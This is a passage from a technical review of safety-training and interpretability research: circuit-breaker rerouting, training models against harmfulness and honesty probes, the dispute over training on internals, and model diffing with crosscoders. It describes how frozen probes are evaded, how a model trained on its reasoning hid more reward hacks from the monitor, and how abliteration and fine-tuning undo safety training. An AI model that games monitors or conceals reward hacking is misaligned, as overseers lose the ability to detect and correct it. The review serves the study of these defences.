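For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and *T* was 150. Over training, the weight on the rerouting loss therefore falls linearly from 10 to 5, while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to 5. Training first concentrates on disrupting the model's representations of harmful text, then puts increasing weight on preserving its representations of other text.

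Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of the model's 32. They trained LoRA matrices in layers 0 to 20 and left the later layers' weights unchanged. The procedure took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Where the loss lets activations go

Suppose activations have only two entries, and the original model's activation on some harmful text is (3, 4). Suppose also that a monitor uses the second entry to measure harmfulness and raises an alarm when that entry is above 2. The table shows some values that training could change this activation to.

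| Activation after training | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss | Length | Monitor's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), no change | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 5 | 3 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| (−16, 12) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| (16, −12) | 0 | 0 | 20 | −12 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 5 | −4 |

For (−4, 3), the dot product is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The loss is zero in all of the last four rows, but the monitor's reading ranges from −12 to 12. The loss compares whole activations, and harmfulness is only one of many things they encode. Training can therefore bring the loss to zero while the part that a monitor reads stays the same, grows or changes sign. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to the original one.

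The unlearning method RMU, by contrast, trains activations toward a random vector. When Zou and colleagues tried this loss on Llama-3-8B, training failed to converge. On Mistral-7B, fewer attacks succeeded with the RMU loss than with rerouting (2.8% compared with 7.0%), but the model scored lower on a test of conversation (7.1 out of 10 compared with 7.5).

Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that the rerouting loss doesn't pull the new activations on different harmful texts towards each other or push them away from the activations on harmless text. They added terms to do both.

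### Changes by layer and token

To see what the training did, Zou and colleagues wrote the opening words of a harmful answer, had the original and trained models continue from them, and compared the two models' activations token by token. They plotted the comparison for three openings.

In Llama-3-8B, the cosine similarity dropped sharply from layer 10 onwards while the model was still reading the opening, before it generated anything. At layer 5 the activations hardly changed. Zou and colleagues expected this because the loss starts at layer 10, but it wasn't guaranteed, since they also trained the earlier layers' weights.

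The activations often became much longer as well, although neither loss rewards this on harmful text, and the rerouting loss doesn't depend on length. For one opening, the length grew greatly at layer 20 but not significantly at layer 10. Very long activations could be part of why the models produce meaningless text. Later layers rescale the residual stream before using it as input, but they add contributions of roughly the usual size to the unscaled stream. If the stream is ten times longer than normal, those contributions can do little to turn it back in a useful direction. Zou and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

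The disruption can also start after the model begins to answer, as it did in Mistral-7B when Zou and colleagues disguised the key word in one opening. The cosine then fell only slightly, while the length in the later layers rose steeply. They describe this as common under attack, with the model starting a harmful answer and then switching to nonsense before it reveals anything harmful. A monitor that reads only the prompt would miss such cases.

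### Rerouting compared with a probe

A simpler defence leaves the model unchanged and stops it when a probe detects harmful text. Zou and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks (MLP probes) on the original models' activations for the same two sets of text. They used activations from layer 16 in Mistral and the last layer in Llama. If the probe flagged any token of an answer, they replaced the whole answer with a refusal. They chose the thresholds so that the probes and rerouting would interfere with about the same share of harmless requests.

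The first number in each cell is the average success rate of harmful requests across five settings, four of which involved attacks. The second is the share of harmless requests refused.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 80.6% / 2.0% | 32.6% / 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% / 3.6% | 9.0% / 6.2% |
| MLP probe | 14.3% / 3.6% | 6.8% / 6.2% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% / 3.4% | 3.1% / 6.2% |

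Rerouting did better on average, but the MLP probe came within four points of it in both models and outperformed it in two of Mistral's five settings. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the probes had an easier test, because the attacks were designed to target the model and not to deceive the probe. However, rerouting required training far more parameters.

The results also show that harmful text was fairly easy to detect in the original models, so rerouting did not create the information needed to detect it. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe and rerouting together, but they do not report testing the combination. To test it, they would have had to decide whether to keep the old probe or fit a new one.

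### From the 2024 results to later tests

The results looked like a large advance in 2024. Across ten settings, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of general ability. The method also worked on models that take images as input and models that call software tools. When the researchers forced a Llama model to begin its answer with a tool call, it carried out 14% of harmful requests after rerouting, down from 82% before.

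Researchers have since found attacks against which circuit breakers do considerably worse, as Simko and colleagues note. Models trained with the method also refuse more harmless requests than the first tests suggested. *X-Boundary* (2025) introduced a similar method with an explicit term for separating harmful activations from harmless ones. In Llama-3-8B, it blocked one strong attack as well as circuit breakers did, and its average rate of refusing harmless requests was 20.05% lower. Without that term, the model treated some harmless requests as harmful because their activations were close to those of harmful requests.

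### Knowledge after rerouting

Rerouting can also serve as an unlearning method if the circuit breaker set consists of text on a dangerous subject. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods for making Llama-3-8B unlearn hazardous biology. They scored each method by how much biology knowledge the model lost, minus how much general ability it lost, on a scale where 1 is ideal. Rerouting scored highest, at 0.96, and reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing.

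Most of the knowledge was still in the model. Che and colleagues also tested the models after changing their weights or activations, and in the strongest of these tests the rerouted model's accuracy returned to 66%, recovering 40 of the 44 points it had lost. Their fine-tuning tests used at most 16 steps, too few for a model to learn that much biology from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining their own models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered text about the dangerous subject out of the training data for some models, and trained others on unfiltered data before applying circuit-breaker training. They then fine-tuned both kinds on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. The filtered models learned nothing about the subject, but the circuit-breaker models quickly recovered their performance on it, so they must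 still have had the knowledge. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose could therefore undo the protection that circuit-breaker training provides.

Another result is harder to explain as lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing each answer in the prompt. The filtered models could usually use the passage, but circuit-breaker training made models much worse at this. The training seems to interfere with how a model handles the subject, whether the information comes from its weights or from the prompt.

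### Which of the four outcomes this is

The labels "concentrated", "distributed", "relocated" and "unchanged" all describe where a model computes a behaviour it still performs. After circuit-breaker training, the model mostly stops performing the behaviour, so none of these labels fits the model as a whole.

Training doesn't change the weights above layer 20. If a researcher copied the original model's activations at the end of layer 20 into the trained model at every token, the remaining layers would produce exactly the original model's output. The components in those layers can still finish a harmful answer, but they no longer receive the input they need. They also can't adjust to the changed input, unlike later layers that adapt when a circuit's output rotates to a new direction.

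Training adds a way of recognising harmful text and disrupting the activations on it. This resembles the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found over intact abilities, except that it takes effect in the middle of the network. It may reuse the original model's way of recognising harm, since probes could detect harmfulness in that model's activations before training. Zou and colleagues measured whole layers and didn't patch individual heads or MLP blocks, so their results can't show whether the recognition and disruption depend on a few components or many.

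### Reading harmful text after rerouting

O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim of circuit breaking as erasing all linearly encoded information about harmful examples, but one measurement suggests that a good deal remains. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) fitted new MLP probes to the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B that Zou and colleagues had released. Using activations from layer 20, the probes classified tokens by whether they came from answers in the circuit breaker set or the retain set, with 99.9% accuracy. Probes fitted to the original model's last layer were 99.7% accurate.

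A refit probe can still separate harmful from harmless text, at least on the kind of text used in circuit-breaker training. The loss doesn't require this separation, as Simko and colleagues point out, but training is likely to produce it by holding one set of activations in place while moving the other. The test was also easy. Bullwinkel and colleagues seem to have split their data by token, in which case tokens from the same answer could appear in both the probe's training and test data. And the harmful and harmless texts came from the same two sets that the model had learned to treat differently.

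The probe could be detecting the disruption, for example from the unusual length of the activations, rather than harmfulness in the original sense. Rescaling all activations to the same length before fitting the probe would be a simple way to check how much it relies on length. Detecting the disruption might be enough for a monitor. Zou and colleagues propose a probe that detects when a circuit breaker has activated and then stops the answer. But such a probe would be useless when an attack keeps the circuit breaker from activating.

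High accuracy on this task is also weak evidence that the model still represents the content of the text. Detecting that an answer is harmful is much easier than identifying its subject, and a model could lose the details while keeping the general category. Fitting a probe for the subject of each harmful answer before and after rerouting would show how much detail is left.

No published work appears to have tested a frozen probe on a circuit-breaker model, or studied such a model with a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder. Evidence from other training methods gives some reason to expect that a frozen probe would become less reliable. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains activations along harmfulness and refusal directions, and recomputes those directions regularly because the original ones stop matching the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*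 (2026) reports that when a frozen probe supplies the training signal, harmful activations can cross its boundary even though a newly trained probe would separate them from harmless ones again.

Whether a frozen probe still works after circuit-breaker training probably depends on the layer. A probe at layer 5 has a fair chance of working, since the activations there barely moved in the examples that Zou and colleagues plotted. At layer 20, a probe's false-alarm rate should stay about the same on text like the retain set, where training held the activations in place, but its detection rate could rise or fall, as in the two-dimensional example. Fitting a probe to the original Llama-3-8B and running it unchanged on both the original and the circuit-breaker version would test this.

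## Training against a probe

Circuit-breaker training changes the activations that a probe reads, but it doesn't use a probe. A developer can also train on the probe's score, penalising the model whenever the probe detects something harmful or dishonest. This could correct faults that don't show in the model's answers. However, the model may instead learn to lower the score while keeping the fault, and the developer can then no longer rely on the probe to find it.

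### The dispute over training on internals

In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called training against a probe "the most forbidden technique". His argument covers any tool that shows how a model arrives at its output, including one that reads its written reasoning. Developers need such tools to notice misbehaviour, but training a model to lower a tool's readings can reward hiding misbehaviour as much as stopping it. Mowshowitz therefore wants developers to train only on outputs and keep the tools for checking. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a shorter version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

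Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that using interpretability in training deserves research. Critics had attacked the company Goodfire for working on this. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to predict what a model would learn from a piece of training data, and then change what it learns. Nanda agrees that losing interpretability as an independent test is the most serious worry. But all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no reason in principle to accept this for outputs but never for internals. Internals might also show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. He adds that nobody has yet established how useful interpretability is as a test.

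Nanda worried more about probes that researchers refit regularly during training than about frozen ones. He guessed that a new probe could probably still read a model trained against a frozen probe, but that training against a long series of new probes might produce activations that no simple probe can read. An experiment can test this guess. Unfortunately, he also expected refitting to make the training more effective.

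### From a probe's score to a training loss

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen compared frozen and refit probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. To study harmfulness, they needed models that comply with harmful requests, so they used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developer had not trained to refuse, and a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after removing its refusal behaviour by abliteration. To study honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

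They first fitted a harmfulness probe to activations at layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset. The probe gives each token the score

*z*(*h*) = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* is the probe's direction and *b* is a constant. A score above zero means harmful. They also tried a non-linear version and sets of 16 probes, in which a single probe's alarm is enough to flag a token.

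At each training step, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scores every token of those answers. The researchers then update a LoRA adapter to minimise

loss = average over tokens of [ Σ max(0, 1 + *z*(*h*)) ] + β · KL

The sum has one term per probe. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, and one with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. The KL term limits how much the model changes on other tasks. It is measured against the starting model on answers to ordinary instructions. β sets the strength of this limit, and was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. The loss does not specify what a good answer to a harmful request would be.

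The researchers compared three ways of treating the probe during training:

- **Frozen:** they keep the first probe throughout.
- **Continuously updated:** after each change to the model, they train the probe further, starting from its current weights.
- **Retrained:** after each change to the model, they discard the probe and fit a new one from scratch.

In the second and third regimes, the probe is fit each time to the same 1,500 labelled answers, run through the current version of the model.

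### How a model gets past a frozen probe

With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. StrongREJECT uses a language model to grade, from 0 to 1, how much an answer would help someone with a harmful aim. The StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 in both models with every type of probe.

The loss penalises high scores on every token, including those in harmless answers, so training can minimise it by shifting all the model's activations in the same direction. If training replaces each activation *h* with *h* − *c* · *w*, every score falls by the same amount, *c*|*w*|². Suppose two harmful tokens score 2 and 1 and two harmless ones score −1 and −2. The average loss is (3 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.25. If all four scores fall by 3, to −1, −2, −4 and −5, the loss is zero and the probe flags nothing, although the harmful and harmless tokens are as far apart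 as before. In the researchers' plots, both groups similarly move together across the probe's boundary.

If training only shifted the old probe's scores, its AUROC would be unchanged, and lowering the alarm threshold would make it useful again. The researchers did not report trying this. They fitted new probes, which had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two starting models. So Mowshowitz was right about the probe used in training, which stopped working without much improvement in behaviour, and Nanda was right that a new probe would still work.

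Once the probe is refitted, the shift no longer lowers the loss, because the new boundary again falls between the two groups. The most reliable way to keep the loss low is then to produce answers whose activations resemble those on harmless text, and the most direct way to do that is to produce harmless answers. This would explain why the other two regimes changed the models' behaviour so much more.

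The table shows harmfulness scores on 40 requests that the researchers had not used to choose which checkpoint to test. Each cell gives the score for plain requests, then the score for requests where an attacker has written the opening words of a compliant answer.

| Probe during training | Mistral, 1 linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear | Llama, 1 linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
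| No training | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Frozen | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.07 |
| Retrained | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.27 |

Refitting the probe mattered much more than its type. Sixteen non-linear probes outperformed a single linear one when updated continuously, but in Llama they did worse when retrained from scratch. For comparison, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its refusal training intact, scored 0.09 on plain requests and 0.59 when the attacker had written the opening.

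The researchers also tried adversarial suffixes, and the models trained with refit probes again scored low on harmfulness, at 0.13 or less. But this attack was a poor test because it also reduced the harmfulness of the untrained models, from 0.73 to 0.52 in Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.34 in Llama. Presumably, adding a string of odd text doesn't help when a model already complies.

On Mistral, training against updated probes gave a better balance of safety and general ability than DPO when both methods used up to 1,000 pairs of answers. With 5,000 pairs, the two were about equal.

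### Recipes and nonsense instead of refusals

At the checkpoints the researchers selected from the continuously updated runs, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but left out anything usable. For example, one script had placeholders where the harmful code should be. Many responses, especially Mistral's, were broken text, which circuit breakers also produce.

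StrongREJECT gives nonsense a low score, so Mistral's score of 0.01 doesn't mean it learned to handle harmful requests well. The broken text seems largely limited to such requests, since the selected checkpoints kept at least 95% of the starting model's average score on knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The trained models also refused no more than 6% of harmless questions that sound alarming, but this is unsurprising because they almost never refuse anything.

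The honesty results look closer to what a developer would want. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against continuously updated probes at layers 20 to 35, which they had fitted to examples of a model lying on instruction. They then tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its stated beliefs under pressure. One prompt called for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote about suppressed records and whistleblowers, while the trained model objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

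The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, to 70% with 16 non-linear probes and to 75% with 16 linear ones. The answers stayed coherent and relevant. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best MASK score in each run and reported the score on the same 100 prompts. With so few prompts, the ranking of the three setups could be due to chance. But a rise of 16 to 28 points is too large for these problems to explain easily.

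### Reading the property after training

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models that had been trained against continuously updated probes. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer on held-out examples.

| Model | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
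| Trained against 16 non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

This counts against Nanda's guess that repeated refitting would make a model hard to probe, and the researchers present it as evidence against a blanket ban on training with interpretability tools. The retrained regime gives the guess a little support, because harmfulness became harder to read in some of the later layers. A monitor at one of those layers might do badly even after refitting, though the best layer remained readable there too (0.84 to 0.90).

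A new probe's success also doesn't show that the original probe still works. In the harmfulness experiments, the continuously updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction. Part of this turn may come from the fitting rather than the model, since many directions can separate the same 1,500 answers. The researchers did not report the angle between two probes fitted to the same model. They also did not patch components, so it is unknown whether the parts that compute harmfulness changed along with the direction.

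A more serious limit is that the main harmfulness test used answers from the existing dataset, not from the trained model. A probe that separates harmful from harmless answers in this test shows that the model still distinguishes them when it reads text it didn't write. But training acted on the model's own answers, so evasion would be most likely there. A stricter test would collect the harmful answers that the trained model still gives and check whether a new probe detects them.

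In a similar answer, the model turned the request into a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the answer was harmless, so a monitor that checked each token separately might raise a false alarm.

For honesty, the high AUROCs come from the same kind of instructed lying that the researchers used to fit the probes. On MASK, where they measured the improvement in behaviour, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72 after training, compared with 0.73 before. Training therefore reduced probe performance only slightly, but the probes were already worse on MASK than on instructed lying.

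Training was also moderate in length, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. Other work has found that training can produce activations that evade probes, so the property might be harder to read after a longer run or a different training method.

### Abliteration and harmless fine-tuning

The researchers next tried to undo the training by removing the refusal direction. This changed the harmfulness score by −0.03 to +0.07 in the four continuously updated models, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The retrained regime was less resistant to this, with increases of 0.18 to 0.22 in three of four models.

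This resistance may reflect the attack's limitations more than how deeply the training changed the models. The attack tool tries 200 ways of removing a direction and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals. A model that answers with recipes and broken text rarely refuses even before the attack, so counting refusals gives the search little guidance. An attack that searched for the most harmful answers would be a better test.

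Ordinary fine-tuning was far more damaging. The researchers trained four of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, which took 75 steps. In the model trained against 16 continuously updated probes, the harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and in the one trained against retrained linear probes it rose from 0.08 to 0.91. The other two also became unsafe. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given the same conversations, went only from 0.11 to 0.12. (When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, it failed as well.)

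The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the safety came from a small update on top of a model without refusals, and that further training overrode this update. Circuit-breaker models also regained hazardous knowledge after harmless fine-tuning. A developer who uses probe training would therefore need to refit the probe and recheck the model's behaviour after every later update.

### Training on written reasoning

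Mowshowitz's warning also covers monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training on that reasoning. Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model, looking for reward hacking, or shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task.

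During the run, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

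In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used to compute the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Training on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline, although with only two runs, other differences between them could explain it.

This resembles the result with the frozen probe, where the monitor's reading also improved much more than the behaviour did. But after training against a frozen probe, harmful and harmless activations were still separable, so a new probe could tell them apart. If a model stops writing about its shortcuts, a new monitor can't recover what the model left out of the text and would need another source, such as the solution itself or the model's activations.

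## Comparing models before and after training with shared features

Model diffing looks for whatever changed inside a model during training, including changes nobody thought to test for, whereas a probe can only detect a property chosen in advance, such as harmfulness. One tool for model diffing is the crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features from one model, but a crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two, so a feature can belong to both models or only to one.

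### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text, at the same layer, and computes one strength *f* for each feature. It then rebuilds each model's activation from these strengths, using a separate decoder vector *d* for each model:

base activation ≈ Σ *f* · *d*(base) + a constant vector

chat activation ≈ Σ *f* · *d*(chat) + a constant vector

Both sums run over all the features. If a feature helps to describe only the chat model, its base vector has nothing to contribute and should end up close to zero. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of the two vectors:

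relative norm = ½ · [ 1 + ( |*d*(chat)| − |*d*(base)| ) / max( |*d*(chat)|, |*d*(base)| ) ]

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature base-only if this value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Here are some invented examples:

| Length of base vector | Length of chat vector | Relative norm | Label |
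|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | base-only |
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.55 | shared |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | chat-only |

### Features that only look new

Early crosscoders seemed to find many features that existed only in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues traced most of these to the L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that limits how many features are active:

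penalty = Σ *f* · ( |*d*(base)| + |*d*(chat)| )

This penalty can cause an error called complete shrinkage. Suppose the base model has a feature, but more weakly than the chat model, and giving the feature a short base vector would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.2 but add 0.3 to the penalty. Training would then shrink the base vector to zero, and the feature would look chat-only.

Another error, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a chat-only copy and a base-only copy. Suppose the feature has a strength of 5 and both its vectors have length 1. A single shared feature adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the loss. The two copies together add 5 × (0 + 1) + 5 × (1 + 0) = 10. Because the totals are equal, nothing in the loss discourages the split.

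Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a method that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, for example an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize long vectors, which removes the pressure to shrink useful ones. It also discourages splitting a shared feature into two copies, because the copies use up two of the limited number of activations instead of one.

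To check which chat-only features were real, the researchers found the multiple of each feature's chat vector that best fits the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, to detect decoupling, and for the part it misses, to detect shrinkage.

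The next table shows how many features each crosscoder labelled as existing only in the fine-tuned model, and what share of those labels were false by this test (a ratio above 0.6).

| Model and training | L1 penalty | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
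| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

### What chat training added to Gemma

With BatchTopK, 133 of the 134 chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B passed the test. That is 0.2% of the dictionary's 73,728 features, while 85% counted as shared. The number of chat-specific features depends on the cutoff, since 301 features had ratios below 0.2 and 979 had ratios below 0.4. With the L1 penalty, only 13 features had ratios below 0.2 and 201 had ratios below 0.4. BatchTopK therefore found more features specific to the chat model, even though it labelled far fewer features chat-only.

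Many of the 134 features are easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, or wants an answer of a certain length. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the harmful-request feature and asked how to make cheese, the model first declined on safety grounds, then explained how. When they strengthened the stereotype feature instead, it warned against generalisations before explaining.

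About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the template tokens that mark conversation turns. To see how much these tokens matter, the researchers ran the upper half of the chat model on the base model's activations, substituting the chat model's activations only at the template tokens. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features did. The result fits Loos and Eberle's (2026) finding in *KV-Cache Patching* that fine-tuned habits and dispositions depend largely on what a model computes at a few system-prompt and template tokens.

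The small number of chat-only features suggests, but doesn't prove, that chat training mostly reuses what the base model has. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. In their L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in nearly the same direction. Some were split copies of a shared feature, but others were almost never active on the same text. In those cases, the two models apparently represented the same concept in the same way but used it in different situations.

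A "shared" feature can also point in different directions in the two models, because the relative norm compares only the lengths of its vectors. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of the shared features had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The rest had either turned further or had imprecisely estimated vectors. If they did turn, a monitor that reads the base vector would get a weaker signal from the chat model, even though the feature is labelled "shared".

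Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in behaviour than the part it reconstructed. The crosscoder did much better on the first few tokens.

### Why narrow changes are easy to miss

Finding no new features in the medical and reasoning models could mean that their training added none, or that the crosscoder failed to detect them. BatchTopK favours shared features because it selects features by how much they reduce the error in both models combined. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other.

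Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, saw this bias in tests on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the concepts found in only one model later than the shared ones. They reduced the delay by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. This usually found more exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives.

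The problem is worse when fine-tuning changes very little. Suppose the base model's activation is (100, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (100, 1). A crosscoder that leaves out the second entry misses the only difference between the two activations, but its squared error is just 1, out of their total squared length of 20,001.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss for the difference itself. If *a* is the base activation and *b* the fine-tuned one, then

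delta loss = | (*b* − *a*) − Σ *f* · ( *d*(tuned) − *d*(base) ) |²

In the example, ignoring the second entry now leaves all of this loss in place. The sum covers only the 80% of the dictionary that the researchers reserved for differences, so shared features can't account for the change. The researchers also had both models answer the same kinds of general prompts, then ran all the answers through both models. This makes the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the crosscoder's training text.

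They tested the method on ten models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Two had learned false facts, one about baking and one about a vote on abortion. Another gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and the last had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

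For each model, the researchers examined the three features with the most extreme relative norms. They counted a method as successful if the trained behaviour could be identified from the texts that most activated a feature and the effects of strengthening or weakening it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with a set of designated shared features succeeded on six, failing on the baking-fact model and all three misaligned Llama models. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

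Two of the ten successes are weaker than the others. Strengthening the features for the secret word, "gold", made the model cautious or fond of riddles but never made it say the word. The word appeared only in the texts that most strongly activated one of the features. The cat feature had little effect unless the prompt asked about animals. The researchers included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text where they could. An outside auditor may not have this data, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

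A method designed to find small differences might also produce false ones. To test this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a version of the relative norm on which 0.5 means equal lengths in both copies, and every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506. None stood out as such features did in the fine-tuned models.

The features often worked in the base model as well. Adding the baking feature to its activations made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. Adding a misalignment feature made it give harmful answers. The later layers of the base model could therefore already turn these features into the behaviour, which supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses those layers. These results don't show whether the base model ever produces the features on its own, and fine-tuning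 may have built the computation that produces them.

### Whether an old dictionary fits an updated model

A crosscoder needs both versions of a model. Someone who already has a sparse autoencoder for the old version might prefer to keep using it, especially if they have spent a long time working out what its features mean.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tested this with Gemma Scope 2, Google's set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others. The table gives the average cosine similarity between activations before and after training, then the same measure for the feature strengths that the unchanged autoencoder computed from them.

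| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The activations hardly seem to change, while the features change a great deal, especially in the late layer. Both can be true because a few large entries can dominate cosine similarity. If an activation goes from (10, 1) to (10, 0), the cosine similarity between the two is 0.995, yet a feature that depends only on the second entry has disappeared. So a similarity of 0.96 or more is poor evidence that a monitor of one small feature still works.

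By the similarities in the table, safety training changed the late layer most, as the other tasks did. Chopra concludes instead that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers most, citing 30 changed features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But Chopra counted ten features for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so these totals only show that three directions stood out in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

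If fine-tuning changed what the model represents, a dictionary that still fits should give different feature readings, so a change in the readings isn't enough to show that the dictionary has stopped fitting. Testing the fit requires measuring how well the features still reconstruct the activations, which Chopra didn't report.

### Five generations of self-training

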